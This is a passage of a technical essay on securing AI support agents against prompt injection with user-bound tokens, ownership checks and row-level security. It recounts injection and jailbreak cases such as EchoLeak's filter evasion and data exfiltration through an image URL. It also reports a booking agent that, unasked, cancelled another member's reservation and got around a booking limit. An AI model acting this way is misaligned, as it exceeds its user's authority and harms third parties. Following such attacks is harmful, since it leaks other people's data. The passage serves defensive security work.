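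### Ben tries again

Suppose the shop adopts delegation for its own order service and withdraws the old key. Ben asks the agent for 500 orders, counting down from his own. The model complies and writes 500 tool calls. The support application attaches Ben's order token to each one, and the order service logs the results:

```
14:02:11  customer-7731 via support-agent  read order 10530  OK
14:02:12  customer-7731 via support-agent  read order 10529  not found
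14:02:12  customer-7731 via support-agent  read order 10528  not found
```

He gets only his own order, whereas the shared key would have given him nearly 500. When he reaches 10482, the service finds the order in the database, but it belongs to Ana, so the service returns the same "not found" message as for an unused number.

Rewording the request doesn't help Ben, because the order service never receives the conversation. A `list_orders` tool wouldn't help him either, provided the service applied the same ownership rule to lists. The log also contains 499 failed requests under Ben's customer number, so the shop can investigate them without blocking anyone else.

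If a gift message on Ana's order carries the injection instead, the agent makes its requests with Ana's token, and the order service refuses any request for data that isn't hers. The model still follows the attacker's instructions, but it no longer has the shop's authority to misuse. The token's subject claim specifies whose authority applies to each request, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do.

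### The two conditions

This result holds only if the user's identity is set where the model can't change it and the resource checks each record against that identity.

A signed token is not enough to meet the first condition, because the application can attach the wrong customer's token. The support application handles many chats at once and may keep a token for each customer. If it chooses the token using a `customer_id` that the model writes into the tool call, Ben can try to make the model write Ana's number. If he succeeds, the application will attach Ana's token, which will pass the signature check, and the order service will treat Ben's request as hers. The application has to choose the token based on the login session that the message came from, as AWS does with its workload token.

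The second condition fails if the order service checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry but doesn't check that the token's user owns the order. Ben's token is valid and permits reading orders, so the service would return Ana's order to him. The shop would have broken object-level authorization despite its modern login system, though it could at least see from its log that Ben made the request.

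One case in AWS's article meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. The agent also searches internal documents, each labelled with a department. The agent's code takes the employee's department from the signed token and adds it to the search as a filter, so the model doesn't choose the department. But the document service would also answer an unfiltered search from the agent, so a bug in that code could expose every department's documents. AWS acknowledges this and suggests a separate collection for each department where a company needs stricter isolation.

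The shop can test the second condition without a model by requesting order 10482 directly with an order token issued for Ben. Testing the first condition means reading the application's code to see how it selects a token and confirming that nothing the model writes can influence the choice.

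## How much a hijacked agent can expose under each model

The risk from a hijacked agent depends on how likely someone is to steer the model into a request it shouldn't make, and how much harm follows when the software carries out that request. Better models, injection filters and stricter system prompts reduce the likelihood. The credential limits the harm because it determines which records the agent can read, whatever the model writes.

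### The numbers for the shop

Suppose one attempt to steer the shop's model succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Published rates vary widely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes 0.2 per cent for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of agents doing office work from the security vendor PromptArmor, results range from 2.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 per cent for Grok 4.5. A plain request for a stranger's order may succeed nearly every time, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5 in the mock shop.

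If the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next try, then

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 100 attempts, this gives about 87 per cent. Ben's chance passes 50 per cent at his 35th attempt, and he could make all 100 in an afternoon. If the shop switched to a model that complied only 0.2 per cent of the time, his chance over 100 attempts would fall to 18 per cent, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to about 86 per cent.

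How many orders an attacker can expose through a hijacked agent depends on the agent's credential. In a shop with 200,000 orders, an agent with a service-level credential can open all of them. With the credential of a support clerk who looks after one region, it can open 5,000, and with a customer's credential, only that customer's orders.

| Credential the agent uses | Orders within reach | Who gains from an attack | Whose data is exposed | What the order service's log shows |
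|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's shared key | 200,000 | Any customer in the chat, or an outsider who plants text and can receive the output | Every customer's | The support application, for every read |
| A clerk's user-bound credential | 5,000 | Anyone whose text the clerk's agent reads, if they can receive the output | Customers in the clerk's region | The clerk, and the agent if the token names it |
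| A customer's user-bound credential | That customer's own | An outsider who plants text and can receive the output | The customer in the chat | The customer, and the agent if the token names it |

The clerk works with a separate agent, which reads customers' emails and sends replies. Ben can't type into her chat, but he can email the shop. If his email hijacks her agent, the agent can look up any of the 5,000 orders she has access to and include them in its reply to him. He gains nothing by hijacking an agent that carries his own token, since he can already read his own order.

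The numbers in the second column are upper limits. At the two lookups per second assumed earlier, Ben would need about 28 hours to read all 200,000 orders through one chat, and the shop might notice him before he finished.

An attack on the clerk is more likely to be noticed if the log records the reads under the clerk's name rather than the support application's. Five thousand reads in an hour look odd for someone who normally opens sixty orders a day, but could pass for a busy hour for the application. The log can also mislead. If an outsider's text hijacks Ana's agent, the log correctly records that Ana read her own orders, which looks normal. It identifies whose authority the agent used and whose data is at risk, but not who wrote the text.

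### How far to trust the 2 per cent

Real attempts aren't independent. Anthropic published a test in September 2026 in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With detectors for injected text switched on, 2.05 per cent of the attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke only 18. The roughly 160 successes were clustered in scenarios where the model was weak.

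The Opus 4.5 results mentioned earlier, also reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show the same pattern. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate over 100 attempts would have been 99 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

The 87 per cent is therefore probably too high for an average agent with a 2 per cent success rate. But the shop doesn't know whether its own agent is one of the weak ones, and if it is, Ben can reuse whatever worked.

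The success rate also depends on the attacker. Anthropic repeated the coding test with a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with the detectors on, the rate rose from 0.39 to 18.21 per cent, and the number of broken scenarios from 11 to all 40. Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, and Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely have that advantage and risk detection with each attempt. Even so, the stronger attacker raised the estimate more than fortyfold against the same model, whereas it could not increase the number of orders that Ben's token can open.

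For a better model to give the shop equal protection, attacks would need a success rate of about 1 in 20 million. That rate would keep the expected loss from 100 attempts below one order, even in the worst case, where one success exposes every order. Anthropic's coding test made 8,000 attempts per model, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

### The agent as an outsider

In *AI Agents Security*, the programmer Oren Eini (writing as Ayende) argues that a company should treat its own agent as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents. He compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison. The prison lets the lawyer in but doesn't assume the lawyer is on its side.

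In his example of an online shop, the agent can read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, which the customer can already see on the website. It can fetch them in bulk, such as every invoice in a date range, and it can check whether an item is in stock but not how many the shop holds. It can't change the database directly, so to add something to the cart it has to use the shop's API, which applies the business rules and keeps an audit trail. If a customer under 18 asks for alcohol, the cart function should reject the request, whatever the model outputs.

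If an agent has only the customer's rights, a customer who persuades it to look up a neighbour's orders should get no further than one who edits the user number in a web address. If the website doesn't check who owns the orders (an insecure direct object reference), the agent will have the same flaw.

Eini concludes that there is "no damage the agent can cause that the user cannot also cause". One of his readers replied that an agent can still cause damage that the user never would. For example, a stranger might share a prompt that looks helpful but hides instructions to buy gift cards and send them to someone else. If a user ran that prompt, their agent would have permission to make the purchase.

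Eini agreed, and separated risk to the user from risk to the system. His example is a grandmother who gets a call from a supposed grandson asking for bail money in gift cards. If she pays, she has a problem but the bank doesn't, whereas a bank teller who falls for the same call creates a problem for the bank too. An agent with the shop's shared key is like the teller, because whoever deceives it can reach other people's records. If it uses Ana's token instead, it is like the grandmother, and the loss is Ana's.

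The user's loss is still unacceptable, but this changes what the shop has to defend against, because a malicious customer and a deceived one no longer pose the same danger to everyone else.

### Equal rights in an inbox and a booking system

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, examine the risk that remains when an agent has exactly its user's rights. One of their cases is an assistant that searches a person's email and calendar, drafts replies and sends them. The user has nothing to gain from a direct injection, because the assistant can't open anything that the user couldn't.

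A third party has plenty to gain from hijacking the assistant, and needs only to send an email or calendar invitation that it will read. Injected text could make the assistant leak confidential plans or move an urgent message to a folder the user seldom opens. It could also alter work the user requested. For example, when the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email, the assistant might hide private information in the reply using invisible characters, so the user could read the draft carefully and still approve it.

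The booking assistant's user may be the attacker. Someone reserving a table might ask for the allergies that earlier customers had recorded, or claim to be planning a surprise party and ask for a friend's bookings that week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the user's own access to the calendar, so that a malicious user can't read or change anyone else's entries. They expect the assistant to be no less useful with this restriction.

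That measure does not address text from hotels and other service providers. A hotel's description could contain instructions to book the most expensive suite, or to copy the user's details into the reservation's comments field, which would send them to the hotel. An event that someone else added to the user's calendar could also contain instructions. The paper also suggests letting the agent see when the user is free without reading event descriptions, which would block instructions in the calendar but not those in hotel descriptions.

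The hostile text can also come from the user. In the paper's customer-service example, an attacker tricks a customer into entering a prompt that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it in a link or an image address. This looks like a direct injection because the prompt arrives in the customer's own message, even though the customer is the victim. The ownership check passes because the data belongs to the customer.

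### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind, which the security company Aim Security named EchoLeak and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. It has the same access as the employee who is asking (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attacker has no account at the company and can't use Copilot, but can email the employee.

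The attack takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a work question and its search retrieves the email. Aim's researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long message that covered many common office topics. They got it past Microsoft's injection filter by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Copilot then put sensitive information from the conversation into the URL of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, without a click, through a Microsoft Teams address that the page's security rules allowed, and this sent the data to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the instructions had come from.

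Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, material Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and preloaded details such as the user's name. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real company.

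Because of the credential, one hijacked conversation could expose only material that one employee was entitled to read, and in practice only the part already in the context. If Copilot had searched with a permission covering the whole organisation, a trainee's question might have brought in the finance director's files. Still, the credential did not protect anything in the employee's own mailbox, which can hold a great deal.

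Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which makes Copilot another confused deputy. A credential that names the employee can't prevent this, because Copilot was using the employee's authority when it followed the outsider's text. The rule quoted earlier from Willison and Bista would, because it would reduce Copilot's rights to the outsider's once Copilot read the email. But Copilot could then reach little of the data it needs to answer the employee's question, which may be why few products work that way.

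Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* calls the attack another instance of his lethal trifecta, which combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A user-bound credential reduces the private data the agent can reach but removes none of the three parts. Microsoft's products still had to stop the outsider's text from steering the model or the image address from carrying data out.

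The limit also applies per user, and an attacker can target many users at once. Anthropic notes that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent it works on. If it works on 2 per cent of them, the attacker gets data from 20 people. With a company-wide credential, one compromised agent could have exposed everyone's data.

### Users with wide access

The shop's clerk can open 5,000 orders. An administrator may be able to open all 200,000, in which case an agent carrying the administrator's token can reach as many as one with the shared key. One of Eini's readers worried about people with such broad access, including bank representatives, HR departments and developers who have just received temporary access to a live system. An agent that is already running when the developer's access is granted may gain that access too.

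Many of these people also read messages from strangers as part of their job. An HR officer opens CVs, and the clerk opens whatever Ben sends her. Their agents therefore have broad access and are often exposed to injected text, and the clerk's agent can also send replies.

User-bound credentials still help here, though less. Ben can attack the shared-key agent by typing into its chat, but he has to get text into something the administrator's agent reads and find a way to receive the results. The log would also show the reads under the administrator's name.

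The shop can reduce the exposure further by limiting the agent's own rights under the overlap rule, since the agent doesn't need every right its user has. Suppose the clerk's agent may read only orders with an open support ticket, and 150 of her 5,000 orders have one. A hijack then exposes at most 150 orders, while the clerk can still read all 5,000 herself. The administrator could also run the agent from an ordinary account and keep the powerful one for work she does herself. But if her job is to search all the orders with the agent's help, neither measure will reduce the exposure much, and the shop has to treat that agent like one with the shared key.

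### One record, or one action

The number of orders within reach is a crude measure of harm, because someone trying to find out where Ana lives needs only one. Under the shared key, he can ask the agent for that order if he knows or guesses its number. If the agent uses each customer's own token, he has to plant text that Ana's agent will read and then get her address out. That is much harder, but the harm to her is the same if he succeeds. In a system like Quarkslab's medical assistant, exposing a single patient's history could be a serious breach, so a hospital can't treat the last row of the table as safe just because its number is small.

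Some of the worst outcomes come from actions rather than reads. If Ana's token allows purchases with her saved card, a hijacked agent can spend her money. The token limits actions to her account, as it does reads, so the agent can cancel Ana's orders but not Ben's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that without this limit, a customer in their furniture shop example might get the chatbot to return somebody else's order. Meta's support assistant seems to have lacked this limit too.

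The limit is less dependable for actions, though, because an agent can involve other people. In the email case, injected text could make the assistant write to a colleague in the user's name and ask for approval of a security-sensitive change. The assistant needs only permission to send email. If the colleague approves, the change is made with the colleague's authority, which may be much greater than the user's. A token that can only read orders prevents this, but the clerk's agent has to be able to write to people.

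## How user-bound flows fail

A company can adopt token exchange and still let Ben read Ana's order. He might get the system to issue a token in her name, or his own token might carry rights that he doesn't have. The order service might accept his token without checking who owns the order, or a cache might return the order before his request reaches the service. Some jobs also run at night, when no user is signed in, so there is no one for the token to name.

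### The attacker picks the user

Suppose a tool lists all of a customer's orders, and the software chooses the token using a customer number that the model writes, which is the mistake described earlier. Ben, who is customer 7731, can then ask for the orders of customer 7730, then 7729. He is enumerating customers instead of orders, and each valid number returns that customer's whole order history. The order service checks ownership correctly every time, and its log records each request as a customer reading their own orders.

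A user-bound flow can fail even when the customer number never passes through the model. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a chatbot whose users had to log in, but whose requests carried a sequential `account_id` that the server trusted. The security firm's testers set it to every value from 1 to 57 and asked each time for a summary of earlier conversations. They asked five times per account because a model's answers vary. The chatbot returned summaries of other users' chats, and some of the summaries included names.

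The developers had installed a filter for injection attempts and told the model to protect sensitive information. The chatbot refused direct requests for the history but complied when the testers presented the request as an exercise in analysis. A stricter filter might have caught that wording, but the server would still have opened the wrong account. The server should have taken the account from the login session and ignored any number in the request.

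In other systems, a trusted service can make requests in any user's name. The security company AppOmni found a flaw of this kind in ServiceNow (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside systems such as Slack. The outside system authenticates with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the sender to a ServiceNow account. For a group of connections meant for AI agents, ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers, and it linked senders to accounts by email address alone. Anyone with the secret and an employee's email address could send messages as that employee, without a password or a second login factor.

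Before agents, this would have achieved little, because the replies went to a preset address that the attacker didn't control. The worst likely outcome was a message to the IT help desk that seemed to come from a colleague. But AppOmni found that the same connection could start any active AI agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never deployed it. One of ServiceNow's example agents could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, the researcher had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role.

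The agent asked for confirmation before each step. The researcher couldn't see its questions, but he only had to wait a few seconds and send a message telling it to proceed. Requiring human approval doesn't protect against an attacker who is the one giving the approval.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, warns that customers may have built their own connections with the same weakness. It advises them to require a second login factor whenever the system links an outside person to an account. A secret can establish which system is calling, but the user's identity needs separate evidence, which the user's own token supplies in a token exchange.

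LangSmith Agent Builder, a LangChain service for making agents without code, authenticated its users and itself recorded their identities. 0xn3va's *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* describes how an attacker could change a recorded identity afterwards. When someone starts an agent, the server saves a job record that includes the user's identity. A separate worker process then reads the record and runs the agent as that user.

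The attack combined four weaknesses. The server saved request fields it didn't use. A clean-up step during saving could turn one of those fields into a second copy of the protected part of the record, and the database kept the attacker's copy. The code that renewed expiring keys didn't check the old key's signature, so it would exchange an invalid key for a valid one in the victim's name. Finally, an attacker could reassign their own agent to the victim, which the attack required.

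An attacker who knew the victim's user ID and organisation ID could then run an agent as the victim and use any outside service the victim had connected, such as Gmail or GitHub. The researcher demonstrated this by reading messages from a test victim's Slack. LangChain fixed the flaw on the day of the report, 6 February 2026, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The renewed key was genuine, so the service that received it had no reason to reject it. A valid signature proves which server issued a key, but that server can still issue a signed key with the wrong name in it.

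These failures are hard to find in the order service's log, where requests appear under the victim's name. The authorization server's records are more useful. If one login session obtains tokens for forty customers, or a customer's token appears when that customer isn't signed in, someone other than the customer is probably choosing the name in the token. The shop can also test for the problem by signing in as Ben and altering every field that might carry an identity, including browser parameters, tool arguments and saved job records. Every resulting token should still be for Ben.

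### The token carries more than the user's rights

A token can name the right person and still grant too much. Okta demonstrated this in June 2026 with an agent that answers employees' questions about pay. The agent reached the salary data through an MCP server with three scopes:

- `Salary:Read:Self`, to read one's own salary
- `Salary:Read:All`, to read everyone's, including the chief executive's
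- `Salary:Write`, to change anyone's

Charlie, an engineer, may read only the first. Alice, who plans compensation, may also read everyone's salary. Bob, who works in the finance chief's office, may read all three.

Okta set up the agent in two ways. In one, the agent was registered as a service app, an ordinary application account, and obtained its tokens through an RFC 8693 exchange. In the other, it had an identity of its own in the company directory and used ID-JAG. Each user made three requests under each set-up, and each request added a scope to the one before:

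| User | Own salary | Own and all salaries | Those, plus changing pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | both granted | exchange granted, ID-JAG refused | exchange granted, ID-JAG refused |
| Alice | both granted | both granted | exchange granted, ID-JAG refused |
| Bob | both granted | both granted | both granted |

The service-app exchange granted all nine requests, including three that exceeded the user's rights. ID-JAG refused those three and granted the other six.

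Okta writes that the service-app path bypassed Charlie's identity "entirely", but the decoded token still names him in its `sub` claim. The evidence consists of tokens and error messages, which show what the agent had permission to request. A salary service that checked Charlie's own rights could still have refused the request or returned only the rows he was allowed to see. A service that checked only `Salary:Read:All` would have shown him the whole payroll.

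The result also depends on how the authorization server is configured. According to Okta, only the application's own grants limited the service-app path, but RFC 8693 does not require a server to ignore the user's rights. During an ordinary exchange, a server can compare the requested scopes with the user's group and issue a token with fewer scopes than the application requested.

The decoded tokens support this reading. In the ID-JAG set-up, the identity provider signed a grant for Charlie that listed `Salary:Read:All`, which he wasn't entitled to. The finance system's authorization server then checked its policy and refused the grant. In the other set-up, that server issued the excessive token. The policy check, not the grant's format, therefore protected the salaries.

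Okta helped write ID-JAG and sells the product that passed its test, so it has an interest in making plain token exchange look unsafe. The test is still a useful warning because Okta describes the service-app approach as a common shortcut and the quickest way to connect an agent.

The shop would have the same problem if it added an `orders:read:all` scope for its clerks, the support software requested that scope in every exchange, and the server granted it to everyone. Ben's token would then carry the scope, and the order service might skip its ownership check because the scope exists to let clerks read other people's orders. If it did, Ben could read all 200,000 orders under his own name.

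To find this fault, a tester can sign in as the user with the fewest rights, request every scope the system defines, and decode the returned token. To fix it, the authorization server can apply the overlap rule when it grants scopes. As a second safeguard, the order service can check that the user named in the token is a clerk before it accepts a clerk's scope.

### The service doesn't check the owner

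A correct token gives little protection if the service that receives it doesn't check who owns the record. A gym's booking system failed this way in 2026, without an attacker or an injection.

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes setting up an agent to book popular classes for him. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, found that the gym's API accepted bookings months ahead of the permitted window. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him higher.

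The user hadn't asked his agent to remove anybody from the list, but it tested whether it could cancel another member's place by trying it on the person at the top. The cancellation went through, and the user moved from fourth to third. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message to him, which explained that the API had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. The agent then told him that it couldn't add the other member back.

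The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the case to 30 April, and ABC News reported it on 10 August from chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied. The agent was acting for a real member and presumably used his login, so a token naming him would not have helped. The API should have checked whether that member owned the reservation.

Other operations in the same API did enforce authorization, as the agent pointed out in a disclosure email it drafted at Bird's request. Those checks may also explain why the agent could remove a stranger from the list but not restore them. A tester who tried one of the protected operations could have concluded that the whole API was safe.

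Australia's cyber security agency responded the next day. ASD (2026) attributed the behaviour to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that its user didn't intend. It advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human approve their actions. It recommended that companies developing online services scan for vulnerabilities and use "appropriate authentication processes". Scanning might have found the gym's flaw, but better authentication wouldn't have helped, because the member's identity wasn't in question.

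In August the security firm Aikido tried to reproduce the incident. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), Aikido built a mock booking site with the same two flaws. The website enforced a seven-day booking limit that the API didn't, and the API's cancellation function didn't check who owned the reservation. Aikido then held ten conversations with Opus 4.6 on an April version of OpenClaw. TechRepublic reports that these included 1,130 messages and tool calls.

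The model got around the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, in five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping itself, and in one of those two it wrote that it shouldn't have tested the function on a real reservation.

The nine runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Every opening prompt told the model to examine the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain booking request. It also left the model's extended thinking off, and its researchers expect more reasoning would have led to more refusals. The cancellations are stronger evidence because no prompt asked for one, but two in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

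In the mock shop described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 refused every cancellation, but the user had asked for each one outright. Aikido's researcher Oliver Smith suggests that safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones. The two tests used different models and systems, so they can't confirm this. Still, they suggest that a model's refusal to cancel a stranger's booking on request is poor evidence that it won't cancel one as a step towards something else.

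The earlier test, which requested Ana's order with Ben's token, covers only reading the order. A tester should also use that token to try changing the order, cancelling it and downloading its invoice, since each operation needs its own ownership check. A missing check shows up in the log as one customer acting on another's order, but only if the shop records the order's owner as well as the caller.

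### Copies that skip the check

The order service can check ownership perfectly and still not protect a copy of the order kept elsewhere. Suppose the support application saves recent results to spare the order service some work:

```
if order_id in cache:
    return cache[order_id]
order = order_service.get(order_id, token)
cache[order_id] = order
return order
```

Ana asks about order 10482, and the application fetches it with her token and caches it. Later, Ben asks for the same order number. The application returns the cached order, so the order service never receives Ben's token and cannot reject the request. If the application keys each cache entry by both customer and order number, Ben's request finds no match in the cache and goes to the order service.

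Ben can read only what the cache holds, which is about 600 orders at any moment if entries last an hour and the agent looks up 600 orders an hour. A search index can expose far more. It is a copy of many documents, arranged for fast searching, and the job that builds it usually reads everything under a service identity. If the shop indexes old support conversations to help the agent with similar problems, Ben might ask about a late parcel and get back Ana's complaint, with her address in it, without having to guess an identifier.

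The shop can label each passage with its owner and filter every search by the logged-in customer, as AWS's example did with departments. The filter has to apply during the search, because if the software first picks the ten best passages from everybody's conversations and then removes other customers' passages, Ben may get no results even though a passage from his own conversation ranked eleventh.

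Labels in an index also go out of date. When a clerk moves to another region, last night's index may still list her as entitled to the old region's tickets. A safer design uses the index only to find relevant document IDs, then fetches the text from the original system with the user's token. This adds a request for each document, but the original system applies its current rules. The search still shouldn't reveal titles or snippets before that check.

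An agent's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, needs the same protection. The chatbot Praetorian tested leaked this kind of stored history. LangSmith's memory store did check ownership, which blocked 0xn3va's first attempt. The agent's tool list was in memory files that belonged to the attacker, so when the agent ran as the victim, it couldn't open them and had no tools. The attacker therefore had to reassign the agent to the victim.

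However, internal requests to that store skipped authentication and took the user from the worker's context, which the worker had filled from the altered job record. The ownership check relied on that identity, so it passed once the agent also belonged to the victim.

Shared notes are harder to divide between customers. If the agent keeps one file on how to solve common problems, a note from Ana's chat might mention her address, and Ben's agent would read it later. Ben could also try to get an instruction into the file for other customers' agents to follow. The shop can avoid both problems by giving each customer a separate memory and letting staff decide what goes into the shared file.

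Leaks from copies do not appear in the order service's log, because the service receives no request. To test for them, the shop can put a made-up phrase in one test customer's order, ask the agent about that order, then sign in as a second customer and try to retrieve the phrase. The tester should search the tool results as well as the agent's replies, since the model may receive the phrase without repeating it.

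### Jobs with no user

The shop's nightly agent for late parcels has no user token to exchange. A developer who discovers this late in a project may be tempted to give the agent an administrator's saved login. The agent would then have very broad access, and the log would attribute its actions to the administrator.

Some platforms obtain the user's permission in advance. In an example from 0xn3va, a LangSmith agent reads its user's calendar every morning at eight and posts a schedule to Slack. The user approves each connection once, and the platform can then obtain fresh tokens until the user removes the connection. This gives the agent a real user to act for, but it also lets the platform act for every connected user at any time, even when they are absent. The LangSmith attack exploited that standing permission.

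The connections also belonged to the user's account, not to individual agents. Someone who impersonated the user could reach every service the user had connected, including those the running agent did not need. If each approval covered only one agent, an attacker who hijacked the calendar agent could reach the user's calendar and Slack but not their code on GitHub.

Saved permission can also outlast the user's rights. Suppose the clerk schedules a weekly report on her region and then moves to another department. If the job record contains a copy of her old rights, she will keep receiving the report. The scheduler should store only a reference to her account, look up her current rights before each run, and stop the job if the account has closed. Ordinary requests should also have no access to the record, so that nobody can replace her account with another user's.

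Advance approval doesn't suit the late-parcel job, because the shop can't expect thousands of customers to authorise an agent to send them apologies. Instead, ordinary code could list the late orders and start a separate agent run for each, using a short-lived token for that customer. If 300 orders were late and one contained a hostile gift message, the hijacked run could read only that customer's orders. A single run that handled all 300 under the shared key could put other customers' addresses into that customer's apology.

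For this to work, the authorization server has to issue tokens for customers who haven't signed in, which is close to the power that ServiceNow gave its outside connections. The shop would need to let only the scheduler request these tokens, and only for customers with a late order. Each token would need to be limited to reading orders and expire within minutes. The scheduler contains no model, so text in a gift message can't change which customer it names. But the code that lists the late orders still needs a service identity, because it has to read across all customers.

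## Limiting the damage when the service identity has to stay

The nightly search for late parcels and the old warehouse database both need a shared key, and a courier's system may accept only one key per company. These systems return any order to whoever holds the key, so the shop's own code has to check that each order belongs to the customer in the chat. Some controls block Ben's request for Ana's order every time, while others only slow him down or make him easier to notice.

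### Filling in the customer from the session

The most direct control is to let ordinary code decide whose orders a tool can read. Suppose `get_order` queries the order database with one shared login:

```
def get_order(order_id):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s",
        order_id)
```

The repaired version adds an ownership condition and takes the customer from the login session:

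```
def get_order(order_id, session):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        order_id, session.customer_id)
```

The tool still takes one argument from the model, `order_id`, and the software adds the session when it runs the call. If Ben asks for order 10482, the database looks for an order with that number belonging to customer 7731 and finds none. Because the condition is part of the query, Ana's order never reaches the agent's software, where a cache or an error message might expose it.

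Some tools need no identifier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, one of which retrieves a link to the customer's last order. A `list_my_orders()` tool with no arguments would be enough for most questions about parcels and would give Ben no identifier to change.

A `list_orders(customer_id)` tool would let Ben pick the customer again, because the model writes the number. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* advises developers to use IDs stored in the session instead of IDs the client sends.

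Several frameworks support session-bound arguments. With LangChain, a developer can pass a context object when starting the agent, and tools read it through a `ToolRuntime` parameter. In an older LangChain guide, the developer marks an argument such as `user_id` with `InjectedToolArg` so that the model doesn't generate it. In both cases the developer still has to write the ownership condition.

MCP Toolbox for Databases, a Google server that connects agents to databases, can put the user's identity into a query by replacing a parameter's value with a field from the user's ID token. Google's *AuthServices* calls these "authenticated parameters". An example on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, selects orders by `user_id` and takes that value from the token's subject claim. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows similar bindings for a user and a tenant (one customer organisation in a shared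 system).

The Toolbox also has "authorized invocation", which rejects calls without a valid token. That alone wouldn't protect Ana, because Ben has a valid token too. In Glama's example, the tool reads an entire confidential table for anyone who passes the check.

Session-bound arguments stop enumeration through every tool that uses them. But the database login can still read all the orders, so a single tool without these arguments exposes the whole table.

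### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

Row-level security guards against that omission by putting the condition in the database. For the shop's orders, a developer would write:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
    USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id', true));
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database tests each row against the policy before it applies the query's own conditions, with a narrow exception for functions that can't leak data. It skips any row that fails. If row security is on and the table has no policy, ordinary queries return nothing.

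The documentation's examples compare each row with the name of the database account. The shop has one account for all its customers, so its policy reads a setting, `app.customer_id`, which the software fills from the session for each request:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = 'customer-7731';
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 10482;
COMMIT;
```

This query has no ownership condition, but it still returns nothing to Ben. The `SET LOCAL` value lasts only until the end of the transaction, the group of statements between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT`. In *SET LOCAL &lt;var&gt; doesn't become undefined after transaction is commited*, a developer posting as Kostya uses the same arrangement to keep tenants' data separate.

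Like Supabase's `service_role`, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row security, and a table's owner normally does too. The owner's exemption is easy to overlook because an application may well log in with the account that created its tables. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policy to the owner too, but it is safer to give the agent an account that owns nothing and has no bypass rights.

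Setup guides often recommend much broader accounts. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases and found that the instructions for 81.5 per cent of them called for more authority than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for root, superuser or all privileges, though 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. The study covers published instructions and code, so it doesn't show which accounts companies use. But a server that connects to PostgreSQL as a superuser bypasses every row policy.

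The researchers' tool, MAP, limits each server process to reading, writing or administration. In their test, it stopped a reporting server from deleting a table. It wouldn't stop Ben, because all his requests are reads and MAP leaves row-level restrictions to the database.

**A setting left on a pooled connection.** A plain `SET` lasts as long as the database connection, and pooled connections pass from one request to the next. The failure takes three steps:

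1. Ana's request borrows a connection, sets `app.customer_id` to her number, and returns the connection to the pool.
2. Ben's request borrows the same connection, through code that forgets to set the customer.
3. The database applies the policy correctly, with Ana's number, and gives Ben her orders.

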